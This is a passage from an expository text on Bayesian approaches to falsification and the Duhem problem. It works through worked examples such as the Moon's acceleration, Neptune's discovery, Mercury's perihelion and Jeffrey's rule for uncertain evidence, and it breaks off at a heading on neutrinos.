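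The zero probability is also a problem for Popper's own theory. He had measured a theory's content by its improbability, 1 − p. If p is zero for every law, all laws have the same content, even though the circle law prohibits more than the ellipse law. Popper responded by adding a "fine structure" that can rank two laws by content even when both have probability zero. The philosopher Langtry calls this "quite bankrupt" because it leaves readers with no idea what Popper means by logical probability.

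### Measuring how much a theory forbids

Popper's definition sorts theories into falsifiable and unfalsifiable, but probability theory also allows for degrees of falsifiability. Nemenman wrote *A mathematical framework for falsifiability* (2015) in response to a dispute about cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely rapidly at the start. The physicist Paul Steinhardt had complained that one version of the theory was flexible enough to explain both positive and negative results from the same experiment.

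Nemenman argues that a theory that allows more possible data sets must give each one less probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Twenty yes-or-no tests have about a million possible results. A theory equally compatible with all of them gives each a probability of about one in a million, while a theory that allows only 1,024, with equal probabilities, gives each of those 1/1,024. If one of the 1,024 occurs, the stricter theory has a Bayes factor of 1,024 over the permissive one. A deterministic theory that predicted the result exactly would have a Bayes factor of about a million over the permissive one. Scientists therefore need no separate rule against unfalsifiable theories, which lose anyway unless their prior odds were enormous. Nemenman applies this to the fossil record. Evolution rules out rabbits in Precambrian rocks, so it gives more probability than creationism does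 to the fossils people actually find.

The argument assumes that an unfalsifiable theory spreads its probability evenly over all possible data, but some unfalsifiable theories do not. Suppose a deterministic theory is combined with a device that flips each record with probability 1/100. The combination forbids no sequence of records, but it gives most of its probability to sequences close to the theory's prediction. It would be unfalsifiable by Popper's definition, while Nemenman's measure rightly reflects its precision. Other theories are too vague to give any probabilities, so a critic who spreads probability evenly over the data is adding an assumption that is not part of the theory.

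Nemenman also worries that this method could reject a true but unfalsifiable theory. This risk is limited if the theory states probabilities. Some results may be at least k times as probable under a given rival as under the true theory. Their total probability is at most 1 under the rival, so it is at most 1/k under the true theory. A rival chosen in advance therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of being favored over the true theory by a Bayes factor of 100 or more.

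Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules fitted to examples predict new ones, measures the falsifiability of a class of rules by counting the patterns of outcomes it excludes. With m yes-or-no tests there are 2^m possible patterns, and a class of deterministic rules excludes every pattern that none of its rules produces. For example, when the tests are on ten different numbers, the rules of the form "yes above some cut-off, no below it" produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns, so the class excludes 1,013. The class of all sixteen rules in Alamino's toy universe excludes nothing, so no set of results could refute it.

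The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of test conditions for which the class can produce every pattern. For the cut-off rules it is 1, because no cut-off gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. If the dimension is a finite number d, the number of patterns the class can produce on m tests grows at most roughly as m^d. The number of possible patterns doubles with each test, so the class eventually excludes nearly all of them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that, for such a class, a rule that fits enough randomly drawn examples will very probably do well on new examples from the same source.

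This theorem requires no prior over the rules. Popper also used a notion of dimension, and he called hypotheses about chance unfalsifiable because their dimension is infinite. But the theorem's conclusion is inductive, since it uses success on past examples as a guide to future ones, and it depends on the assumption that both come from the same source. By Popper's standards, that assumption is a claim about the world that we cannot derive from logic.

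### Does refutation require a rival?

Costa equates falsification with the collapse of a theory's posterior relative to a rival's, and presents this as the mathematical form of Popper's own view. On Costa's reading, Popper held that no single observation can logically falsify a theory, and that rejecting a theory is meaningful only when a better rival exists.

*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* supports only part of this reading. Popper says that conclusive disproof is impossible, that a few stray observations are not enough to refute a theory, and that scientists choose the theory that best holds its own in competition with others. But the falsifying hypothesis he requires only describes an effect and need not be a rival theory. He also gives falsification and replacement by a more testable hypothesis as alternative reasons for dropping a theory, so neither depends on the other.

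His historical examples also support this. Popper writes that theorists almost always look for a better theory because the old one has been falsified. For example, the physicists Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim falsified the existing formulas for the radiation of hot bodies, and this led to quantum theory. If falsification required a better rival, it could not have happened before the new theory existed. Costa relies mainly on Popper's books of 1963 and 1972, so Popper may have changed his mind, but his earlier account of falsification does not require a better rival.

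In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), the physicist David Deutsch treats scientific theories as explanations and rejects assigning probabilities to them. An explanation is bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, if it conflicts with other good explanations, or if one could easily adapt it to account for anything. A failed prediction makes a theory "problematic", but scientists can refute the theory only when they have a good rival explanation of the same facts, and even then only tentatively.

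By this standard, results can refute a theory without contradicting it. Suppose one theory predicts a particular result and another allows any of ten. If the predicted result occurs every time, the permissive theory has made no false prediction, but it leaves the regularity unexplained, so Deutsch counts it as refuted. Nemenman's method leads to the same conclusion if the permissive theory spreads its probability evenly, since ten such results favour its rival by ten billion to one. Deutsch's method also works when a theory assigns no probabilities, but it does not specify how many repetitions count as a regularity. Deutsch accepts this because the method is meant to find errors, not to certify theories as true or probable.

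Deutsch has a further reason for avoiding credences in theories. General relativity and quantum theory are inconsistent with each other, so at least one of them is false, and Deutsch presumes that both are. Yet physicists rightly expect the predictions of both to succeed in any experiment that anyone now proposes, so their confidence cannot come from a high credence that the theories are true. A Bayesian can reply that the credence belongs to a weaker hypothesis, that the theory's predictions are accurate within a certain range. For Deutsch, though, that hypothesis would leave the accuracy unexplained. Likewise, when a theory is refuted, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of its negation to 1, but a bare negation such as "gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime" explains nothing.

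Deutsch also rejects methodological rules of the kind that Popper proposed for statistical hypotheses. Such a rule tells scientists to treat certain improbable results as a problem. Deutsch thinks it cannot make an untestable theory testable, because it is a rule about how scientists should behave and not a claim about nature. He concludes that theories involving chance can be useful approximations, as they are for dice, but cannot be fundamental descriptions of the world. Bayesians do not need Popper's rule, because they can compare the likelihoods of two statistical hypotheses directly. But they need conditionalization to turn likelihoods into new credences, and that is also a rule about how people should think, so Deutsch's objection applies to them as well.

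## When a prediction rests on several assumptions, which one is refuted?

Newton's law of gravitation alone does not predict where Uranus will be. To calculate its position, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the Sun and the other planets, and must assume that no unknown body is pulling on Uranus. If astronomers then observe Uranus somewhere else, the law or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the contradiction does not show which.

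Let h be a theory, and let a be the auxiliary assumptions it needs to yield a prediction. If h and a together imply that E will not occur, and E occurs, then modus tollens refutes the conjunction "h and a", but h may still be true if a is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in general in 1906. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes him on the error behind a failed prediction: "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

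### The stronger thesis

Duhem's point concerns logic, and few philosophers dispute it. A stronger claim, often called the Quine–Duhem thesis after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, is that evidence can never justify blaming one part of a refuted conjunction more than another. Supporters of this claim accept that scientists treat theories and auxiliaries differently after a failed prediction, but attribute this to considerations other than evidence, such as simplicity or a reluctance to change established beliefs.

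Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, offers a counterexample. Two companies, in Madison and Middleton, make tests for tuberculosis, and each has tried its test on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without. The estimated probabilities of a positive result are:

| | Madison test | Middleton test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
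| Patient does not | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Suppose a doctor thinks that the patient is healthy and that the test came from Madison. Together these claims give a negative result a probability of 0.998, but the result is positive. Whichever company made the test, a positive result is at least 198 times as probable if the patient has tuberculosis as if the patient is healthy, so it is strong evidence against the claim that the patient is healthy. It is weak evidence about which company made the test, favouring Madison by a factor of 1.007 if the patient has tuberculosis and Middleton by a factor of 2.5 if not.

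According to the thesis, evidence can *never* affect the two parts differently, so one counterexample refutes it. The comparison needs no priors, but it does need all four likelihoods, which the companies' trials supplied. Nobody has run trials to find out how probable the observed orbit of Uranus would be if Newton's theory were false and there were only seven planets. Sober lists this probability among the quantities that are hard to interpret objectively. In most of science, then, working out how strongly a failed prediction counts against each assumption requires numbers that are partly a matter of judgement.

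### What follows from the refutation alone

Strevens isolated the part of the problem that needs the fewest such numbers. Suppose someone learns only that "h and a" is false. With priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, and with h and a independent, conditionalization gives:

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.54 | 0 |
| h true, a false | 0.36 | 0.783 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 0.130 |
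| Both false | 0.04 | 0.087 |

The theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, and the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. In general, h can now be true only if a is false, and the prior probability of that combination is P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)]. Dividing by the prior probability that the conjunction is false gives Strevens's formula:

P(h | not-(h and a)) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)].

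If the prior of h is strictly between 0 and 1, this is zero exactly when P(a | h) = 1. A contradiction therefore eliminates a theory only if the auxiliaries are certain given the theory. The user of the number machine could eliminate rule A at its first wrong output because no auxiliary was in doubt. In the next table, the prior of h stays at 0.9 while the prior of an independent auxiliary varies.

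| Prior of a | h afterwards | a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Independence also makes the result simple to state in odds. The contradiction multiplies the odds on h by the prior probability that a is false, and the odds on a by the prior probability that h is false, so the claim that was more probable beforehand loses less.

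Real predictions usually need many auxiliary assumptions, and small doubts about each can together protect a theory. If ten independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.6. If the prediction fails, h again falls to 0.78, while each assumption falls only from 0.95 to 0.89. An astronomer should then think that at least one of the ten is probably wrong, but still be fairly confident of each.

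### The Moon's acceleration

When a prediction fails, scientists learn both that it failed and what happened instead. The philosopher Jon Dorling took this into account in his 1979 analysis of a nineteenth-century problem about the Moon. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he works through the case again and varies its numbers.

The Moon appears to speed up slightly in its orbit over the centuries. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated. In the 1850s John Couch Adams found and corrected a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, after which the theory no longer predicted the observed acceleration. The same observations now counted against Newton's theory, but astronomers treated them as a minor embarrassment.

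They blamed the auxiliary assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers measured time by that rotation, so if friction from the tides was slowing it, the Moon would appear to speed up. Let h be the relevant part of Newton's theory, and let a be this assumption. Dorling starts with the same priors as before, 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, and estimates how probable the observed acceleration E is under each combination.

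| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| h true, a false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.897 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.100 |

If a is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and the chance that it has the right direction and the right size to within 10 percent is 1/20. If a is true and Newton's theory is false, a rival theory must explain the acceleration. Most serious rivals explained it no better than Newton's theory did. Others, such as theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed, tended to predict far too large an effect. Dorling therefore assigns only 2 percent of the rivals' probability to theories that predict an effect of the right kind, and multiplies this by 1/20, the chance that the effect is the right size.

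The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The factor of 1/20 appears in every positive likelihood, so it cancels, and a vaguer measurement would have given the same posteriors. The posteriors do depend on the assumption that only 2 percent of rival theories would predict the acceleration. If nearly every rival had predicted it, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.78, as in Strevens's calculation.

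Dorling thinks that theories in the social sciences are seldom protected in this way. On his reading, Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When they rose, Marxists could blame an auxiliary assumption, such as one about how little power workers had. But most rival theories had led people to expect the rise, so the failed prediction also counted seriously against Marx's theory.

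### The other routes from evidence to theory

Strevens objected that a calculation like this one mixes two effects. The evidence refutes "h and a", but it can also bear on h by other routes, for example by being something that h's rivals make improbable. The odds on h after learning E separate the two:

P(h | E) / P(not-h | E) = [P(h) / P(not-h)] × P(not-a | h) × [P(E | h and not-a) / P(E | not-h)].

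The first two factors give Strevens's formula in odds form. The last factor compares how well the rest of h and the rivals of h predict what was observed. In the lunar case the three factors are 9, 0.4 and 2.43, which gives odds of 8.74 to 1, or a probability of 0.897.

Some of Dorling's other priors show that the last factor can completely change the verdict. Each cell in this table gives the posterior of h, then that of a.

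| Priors of h and a | Learning only that "h and a" is false | Learning the Moon's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 0.90 and 0.003 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.08 and 0.91 | 0.75 and 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.13 and 0.78 | 0.56 and 0.07 |

In the last two rows, the auxiliary starts out more probable than the theory. Given the refutation alone, the theory would be more likely to be false, but given the full evidence, the auxiliary is. The claim that starts out less probable is therefore not always the one to give up.

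A failed prediction can even raise the probability of the theory behind it. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, by measuring how an iron cylinder turns when its magnetization changes. Careful versions of the experiment gave an effect that differed from the prediction by a factor of two. The calculation was simple and nobody could think of a disturbing influence, so Dorling puts the odds on the auxiliary assumptions at 1,000 to 1 or more. The refutation alone would then divide the odds on the theory by about 1,000. But a turn of anything like that size would have been extremely improbable without such currents. If its probability was one in 100,000 without them and close to 1 with them, this multiplies the odds on the theory by 100,000, for a net rise of about a hundredfold. Physicists accepted the currents,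 and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor of two.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that it is a much stronger idealization than it looks to treat the evidence as if we had learned only that "h and a" is false. In the equation for the odds, Strevens's formula gives the whole effect of E on h only if the last factor is 1, which requires E to be exactly as probable when h is true and a is false as when h is false. Neither the Moon example nor the iron cylinder example meets this condition. Strevens offers the formula as a measure of one component of the effect, and it measures that component exactly. But a scientist deciding whether to keep a theory needs the total effect, and the examples suggest that the component Strevens sets aside is often the larger one.

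### Does the calculation find the faulty assumption?

Mayo accepts the arithmetic but denies that it solves Duhem's problem. She compares the calculation to a homework assignment in which the student knows which assumption scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give that answer. Someone who swapped h and a throughout the lunar calculation, including in the likelihoods, would blame Newton's theory instead, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which probabilities are right. Sober likewise argues that a solution based on subjective priors gives other people no reason to assign blame the same way.

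One of Mayo's more specific complaints is weaker. She notes that a prior of 0.9 for Newton leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of, and that the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended leaving much more. But if we lower the prior to 0.5 and change nothing else, the theory falls only to 0.49, and the auxiliary still falls to 0.015. The weak point is the 2 percent, because when most of the rivals' probability belongs to theories nobody has formulated, it is hard to say what share of them would make the Moon speed up.

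Mayo would ask instead which claims have passed severe tests, meaning tests that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one. The assumption about the Earth's rotation had not passed such a test, so the Moon's acceleration gave no good grounds for rejecting Newton's theory. The acceleration also did not show that the assumption was false, so in her view it did not justify giving the assumption a posterior of only 0.003. Astronomers needed separate evidence of tidal friction before they could conclude that it was responsible.

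Bayesians can agree with Mayo that the auxiliary should be tested separately to find the fault. A measurement of the Earth's rotation might, for example, give a result that is 1,000 times as probable if nothing is disturbing the rotation as if something is, whether or not Newton's theory is true. The probability of the auxiliary would then rise from 0.003 to 0.75, and that of Newton's theory would fall from 0.897 to 0.22. In fact, later evidence counted against the auxiliary, because it showed that the tides slow the Earth's rotation. Before anyone has done such a test, Mayo would withhold judgement, while a Bayesian would give a provisional verdict that is no more reliable than the estimates used to reach it.

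### Uranus

By the 1840s, Uranus was almost two arcminutes away from its calculated position, about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width and far more than astronomers' measurement errors. Some wondered whether Newton's law of gravitation held so far from the Sun. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France instead gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every body large enough to disturb Uranus, and each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be.

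On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest pointed the Berlin Observatory's telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated for Neptune. They found the planet within an hour, no more than about a degree away (Whitmore, 2026, *Legacy and Refinements*). If Neptune was equally likely to be anywhere along the 360 degrees of the zodiac, the chance of its lying within a degree of a given point was 2/360, or 1 in 180. Finding it there therefore raised the odds that Le Verrier's calculation was right, rather than a lucky guess, by a factor of up to 180. It did much less to favour Newton's law over a slightly different law of gravity, because that law would have predicted nearly the same position.

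The case for a planet was already strong before anyone saw it, because the errors in Uranus's position followed a pattern. Costa presents a model, credited to Edwin Jaynes, that compares two explanations of these errors. On the first there is no planet, and the errors are random noise with standard deviation σ. On the second, a planet adds an effect of the form A × gᵢ to the i-th observation. The numbers gᵢ describe how a planet in a given place would disturb Uranus over time. The unknown strength A has a normal prior centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor for the planet is

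(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²].

Here z measures how closely the errors follow the pattern g, in standard deviations, and λ is τ²/σ² times the sum of the squared gᵢ. The first term is the penalty for leaving A adjustable. If λ = 100, it divides the Bayes factor by about 10. The Bayes factor is then 0.16 for z = 1, which favours noise, about 9 for z = 3, and about 24,000 for z = 5.

Costa reports that the factor for Uranus was so large that Neptune's existence was practically certain before its discovery, but gives no figure. The formula also somewhat overstates the evidence for Neptune, because it treats g as known. Adams and Le Verrier had to work out the planet's position from the same errors it was meant to explain. A fair calculation would also average over the possible positions, which would lower the factor.

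Newtonian gravity barely lost credibility because the assumption that failed, that there was no planet beyond Uranus, had never been very secure. William Herschel had discovered Uranus only in 1781, so another distant planet was easy to believe in. With a prior of 0.99 for Newton's theory and 0.5 for the assumption, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability only to 0.98.

### Mercury

Le Verrier later found a problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) of this movement per century. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed the same kind of solution as before, this time one or more bodies between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, but never found it. In 1915 Einstein showed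 that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

Costa compares general relativity with Newton's theory plus Vulcan. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 arcseconds per century. General relativity has no adjustable constant here, so its density at a reading of 43 is the peak of the normal curve, 0.798. Vulcan's mass and distance are unknown, so Costa gives its effect a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20. This spreads the prediction so widely that its density at 43 is only about 0.002. The Bayes factor for general relativity is therefore about 400. That is strong evidence, but someone who started with odds of 10,000 to 1 on Newton could still have preferred Vulcan.

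The failed searches make the difference far larger. Costa treats them as a second measurement of Vulcan's effect, of zero with a standard deviation of 5. Combining this with the prior gives a distribution for the effect centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4.85, so 43 is now almost nine standard deviations from zero. Costa gives the final Bayes factor as about 6 × 10¹⁷, although the stated inputs give about 7 × 10¹⁷.

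This Bayes factor is less reliable than its size suggests. It depends on the far tail of a normal curve and on the 5 arcseconds chosen to represent decades of unsuccessful searching. If we double that figure to 10, the Bayes factor drops to about 2 million. That still strongly favors general relativity, but nearly all of the original factor came from one assumption about how thorough the searches were. The calculation also covers only one way of reconciling Newton's theory with the observations. Searches for a planet would have been less able to rule out other explanations, such as a thin cloud of matter near the Sun.

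General relativity's prediction also rests on auxiliary assumptions, including the accuracy of the 43 arcseconds. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke defended a rival theory whose prediction Dorling puts about 5 arcseconds lower. Dicke argued that astronomers had probably overlooked small effects, and that correcting for them would move the figure towards the rival's prediction. Suppose Dicke thought the official figure had a 10 percent chance of being accurate. Suppose also that, if it was inaccurate, a reported 43 had a probability of 0.05 under general relativity and 0.2 under the rival. The probability of the report is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 under general relativity and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under the rival, so the exact match would count slightly against general relativity. Dorling considers this reasoning sound, even though physicists later abandoned the rival theory because of laser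 measurements of the distance to the Moon.

### What an ad hoc assumption costs

Philosophers call a new auxiliary ad hoc if the only reason to accept it is that it removes the contradiction. The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc, because astronomers had other reasons to expect more planets and could use the hypothesis to work out where to look. The Vulcan hypothesis was not ad hoc in 1859 either, since Le Verrier was repeating a method that had just succeeded. It became ad hoc when the searches failed and its defenders needed further assumptions to explain why nobody could see the planet.

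The cost of an ad hoc assumption shows up in the prior. Suppose that h has a prior of 0.9, and that a has a probability of 0.6 and is independent of h. Its falsity then has a probability of 0.4, which covers every way in which a could be false. If there are 1,000 equally probable ways and only one of them, a*, fits the data, the prior of "h and a*" is 0.9 × 0.4/1,000 = 0.00036. Now suppose that "h and a*" predicts the data with certainty, while the rivals of h, with a total prior of 0.1, give the data a probability of 0.5. The posterior of h is

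0.00036 / (0.00036 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.007.

The contradiction lowers the theory's probability from 90 percent to less than 1 percent without refuting it. Learning only that "h and a" was false would have lowered the probability to 78 percent.

Choosing Vulcan's details after seeing the data gives it a higher likelihood than the adjustable version, but lowers its prior by about the same factor. A defender of Newton could propose a Vulcan whose effect is exactly 43 arcseconds per century, which would predict the reading as well as general relativity does. But under Costa's original prior for Vulcan, the probability of an effect within half an arcsecond of 43 is only about 1 in 500, and after the failed searches it is about 1 in 10¹⁸.

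Costa connects this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only protect its central theory from failures. On Costa's account, a progressive change raises the probability of the data as a whole given the theory, and a degenerating change lowers it. This makes the distinction more precise, but it relies on priors that reflect how plausible an auxiliary was apart from the anomaly. A defender who decides, after seeing the anomaly, that a* was probable all along can avoid the penalty without breaking any law of probability. Others can then ask for evidence of a* independent of the anomaly, such as Galle's telescopic observation of Neptune.

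## What if the observation itself was wrong?

The astronomers who attributed the errors in Uranus's predicted position to an unseen planet assumed that they had recorded its actual position correctly. But records can be wrong. If someone conditionalizes on a wrong record, later conditionalization can't correct the mistake, because it never moves a probability away from 0 or 1.

Suppose the number machine really follows rule A, which doubles its input. For n = 3 it displays 6, but the user misreads this as 8. The probability of A falls to zero, leaving C and D with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The user then enters 4, and the machine displays 8, as A predicted. C predicted 16 and D predicted 14, so their probabilities fall to zero too, and no probability is left to rescale. A sensible user would check the earlier reading. But the user already assigns probability 1 to the output for n = 3 having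 been 8, and conditionalization cannot lower a probability of 1.

The proof takes one line. If P(H) = 0, then P(H and F) = 0 for any further evidence F, so

P(H | F) = P(H and F) / P(F) = 0, provided P(F) is not zero.

The negation of the evidence also stays at probability 0, so the evidence itself stays at 1. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of a scientist who conditionalizes on a measurement and later learns that a laboratory assistant misreported it. The scientist would remain certain of the false measurement even after the assistant confessed.

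A mistake of this kind can do less harm to predictions than to the theory. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on the law that all ravens are black and spreads the rest evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens. If the first 10,000 ravens are all black but the observer records one as white, the probability that the next raven is not black comes out as 1 in 5,001, when it should be about 1 in 100 million. This probability keeps shrinking as more black ravens appear, but the law's probability stays at zero even if the law is true.

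In practice, scientists who discover a bad record go back to their earlier priors and repeat the calculation without it. That works, but it isn't conditionalization, and it requires a separate judgement about when to discard a record. Rescorla proposes a more systematic remedy in which people condition on events that have probability zero. Bayes' theorem would divide zero by zero in these cases, so Rescorla uses the same kind of mathematics that is used to condition on exact readings on a continuous scale. The drawback is that a person's ordinary credences no longer determine what to believe next. A scientist who gave zero probability to "the reading was 6" needs separate conditional credences for that case. Rescorla proposes further norms to constrain them, but acknowledges that the approach does not cover every case in which evidence undermines a certainty.

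### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Another approach is to avoid becoming certain of the evidence. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey argues that experience often gives us no sentence to conditionalize on. He borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which a listener plays a recording of Shakespeare, knowing that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinking them about equally likely. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes 90 percent confident that it is Gielgud. Something about the sound justified the change, but few listeners could say what it was.

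Jeffrey's rule starts from the new probability of the evidence, whatever produced it. If e is the uncertain evidence, then

P_new(H) = P_old(H | e) × P_new(e) + P_old(H | not-e) × P_new(not-e).

The new probability of H is an average of the probabilities it would have had after learning e and after learning not-e. Meacham (2015) shows in *Understanding Conditionalization* that ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which e gets a probability of 1.

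Suppose that H forbids e, that its only rival gives e a probability of 1/2, and that each has a prior of 1/2. Then P_old(H | e) = 0, and

P_old(H | not-e) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

If a glimpse makes e 95 percent probable, the new probability of H is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.033. The next table shows the new probability of H for different probabilities of e.

| New probability of e | New probability of H |
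|---|---|
| 0.25 (its old value) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0 |

The theory can now recover. If a closer look lowers the probability of e from 0.95 to 0.01, the probability of H rises from 0.033 to 0.66. However, Jeffrey's rule can't raise a theory's probability if it is already zero, because every term in the average would then be zero.

The rule gives the right answer only if the experience doesn't change the probability of H given e or the probability of H given not-e. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. Suppose H is the law that all ravens are black, and e is the claim that a particular raven, seen at dusk, was white. If the observer also noticed several pale ravens behind it, the law would lose probability even if that particular raven turned out to be black. The observer would then need to divide the possibilities more finely, to include the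 colors of the other birds.

A more serious difficulty is that the 95 percent depends on the prior for e as well as on the glimpse. In the example, e had a prior of 1/4, or odds of 1 to 3, and the glimpse raised these to 19 to 1, a Bayes factor of 57 in favour of e. Suppose someone with a prior of 0.99 for H has the same glimpse. Their prior for e is only 0.005, and the same Bayes factor raises it to 0.22, which leaves H at 0.77. If they instead set e at 0.95, because that is how convincing such glimpses usually are, H would fall to 0.05. Jeffrey's rule permits either input, so someone who ignores how improbable e was beforehand will give up well-supported theories too easily.

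The order of the evidence can also matter. If one glimpse sets e at 0.95 and a later one sets it at 0.6, the probability of H ends at 0.27, but in the opposite order it ends at 0.033. Describing each independent glimpse by its Bayes factor avoids this, because the product of two factors is the same in either order. Someone then has to estimate the factors, however.

Rescorla thinks Jeffrey's rule is useful in some circumstances but doubts that it can fully replace ordinary conditionalization, because so many scientific applications of Bayesian methods rely on conditionalization.

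### Conditioning on the report

One can also keep conditionalization and change what counts as the evidence. A scientist who reads 5.17 on a display can conditionalize on "the display read 5.17" rather than on the claim that the true value is 5.17. A noise model then gives the probability of that reading for each possible true value.

With H and its rival as before, let r be the report that e occurred, and suppose that reports are wrong 1.7 percent of the time. The probability of r is 0.017 under H, since the report would have to be wrong, and 0.5 under the rival. The posterior of H is

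0.017 / (0.017 + 0.5) = 0.033,

the same as Jeffrey's rule gave. In this calculation, though, the 95 percent probability of e is a result, which follows from the priors and the error rate, so two people with different priors will automatically reach different values.

Conditioning on the report also lets a theory recover fully. Suppose an instrument has a 2 percent chance of being broken. A working instrument is always right, and a broken one reports e or not-e at random. After the instrument reports e (call this report r), the probability of H falls from 1/2 to about 0.02. If a technician then finds that the instrument was broken, r is equally probable under both hypotheses, and H returns to 1/2 even though the scientist remains certain that the instrument reported e.

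The scientist needs to know how likely each particular wrong report is, as well as how often reports are wrong. Suppose H and its rival each start with a probability of 1/2. H predicts a reading of 5.11, and the rival spreads its probability evenly over the 100 readings from 5.00 to 5.99. A clerk miscopies 1 percent of readings, and the notebook says 5.17. If a miscopied reading is equally likely to become any of the other 99, this entry has a probability of only about 0.0001 under H and 0.01 under the rival, so the probability of H falls to about 0.01. But if the clerk's only mistake is to copy a final 1 as a 7, 1 percent of the time, the entry has a probability of 0.01 under H as well, and the probability of H stays at about 1/2.

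This approach still assumes that the report is certain. The scientist may have misread the display, so the evidence should be "I seem to remember that the display read 5.17". Each such revision makes the evidence less open to doubt but requires another error rate. Jeffrey's example of the recorded voice suggests that these revisions don't always end in a sentence anyone could state.

### Regularity and Cromwell's rule

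A more general safeguard is regularity, the requirement that no contingent claim (one that logic neither guarantees nor rules out) should have a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

John Kemeny and Abner Shimony each defended regularity in 1955 with an argument about bets. Someone who gives H a probability of zero should be willing to give away a ticket that pays its holder $100 if H is true. This person may lose $100 and cannot gain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak Dutch book, because the loss is possible but not guaranteed, and questions whether being vulnerable to one is so bad.

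A ban on zero priors is much weaker than a ban on zero posteriors. The four rules for the number machine all had positive priors, and conditionalization still eliminated three of them. A ban on zero priors therefore doesn't protect a theory from a wrong record if the user treats the record as certain. The ban helps the theory keep a positive posterior only if "the record is wrong" also has a positive prior and the user conditionalizes on the report instead of the fact.

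A ban on zero posteriors rules out conditionalizing on any contingent evidence, including reports, because conditionalizing on E gives not-E a probability of zero. Defenders of this stronger ban can use Jeffrey's rule instead, but they then have to reject the assumption of noiseless data as a description of any real experiment. They can still use that assumption as an approximation.

When there are infinitely many possibilities, even a prior can give zero to something that might be true. An even spread over a coin's possible biases gives zero to "the coin is fair", just as an even spread gave zero to the law that all ravens are black, and this doesn't seem incoherent. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti raised a similar problem about a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If each ticket had a one in a billion chance of winning, the first two billion tickets would have a total probability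 of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive chance also gives a total above 1 for enough tickets, so each ticket must get zero, although one of them will win. A probability of 1 doesn't always mean certainty either. Meacham points out that one should give probability 1 to getting at least one tail in an endless series of fair coin tosses, without being certain of it.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed giving such possibilities infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. This satisfies regularity but does little to help a wrongly dismissed theory recover, because multiplying infinitesimal odds by any finite Bayes factor leaves them infinitesimal. The theory could regain a non-infinitesimal probability only if the evidence favoured it infinitely more than its rivals, for example by ruling them all out. Another response is to drop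 regularity and hold that "the coin is fair" is more probable than a contradiction, even though both get the number zero.

None of these objections applies to most of the examples here, which use finite lists of hypotheses. Every hypothesis on such a list can have an ordinary positive probability, so regularity is easy to satisfy. But regularity doesn't specify how probable an error should be, and that can decide whether a theory survives.

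### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

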